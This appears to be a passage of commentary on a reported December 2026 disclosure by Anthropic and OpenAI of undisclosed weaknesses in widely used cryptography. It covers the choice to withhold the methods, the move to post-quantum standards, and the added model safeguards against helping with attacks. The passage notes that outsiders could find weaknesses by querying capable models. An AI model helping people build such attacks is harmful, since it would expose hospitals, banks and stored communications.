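In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had already told the US government. They did not say which algorithms were affected or whether they had found the same weaknesses.

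The companies kept the methods secret but revealed that the weaknesses exist. That gives a rival laboratory a reason to look for them, but no indication of where to look. Saying nothing would have hidden more, but it would also have given defenders no new reason to hurry. Defenders can protect themselves without knowing how the attacks work by switching to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and are not affected by these weaknesses.

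This makes cryptography a better candidate for a short delay than GPT-2 was, because the replacement already exists and the main obstacle is the time it takes to install. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. If nobody else finds and uses the weaknesses for seven months, the two companies should be safe from them.

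Other organisations, such as hospitals or small banks, may need longer because they may depend on equipment that only its manufacturer can update. Switching also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker who learns the method in 2028 could still read messages recorded in 2026.

Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An outsider who could never have found a weakness in it alone might now find one by asking a capable model, a problem that Gross's wartime officials did not have. The companies therefore have to restrict the model's help as well as their own papers. The safeguards cannot stop a laboratory that has its own model, and the companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

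It will be hard to judge whether the secrecy has worked. If no attacks follow, it could be because nobody else found the weaknesses, defenders switched in time, or the attacks were never practical. The interval between the two companies' discoveries would give some idea of how long such a secret can last, but the companies are also withholding the exact dates.
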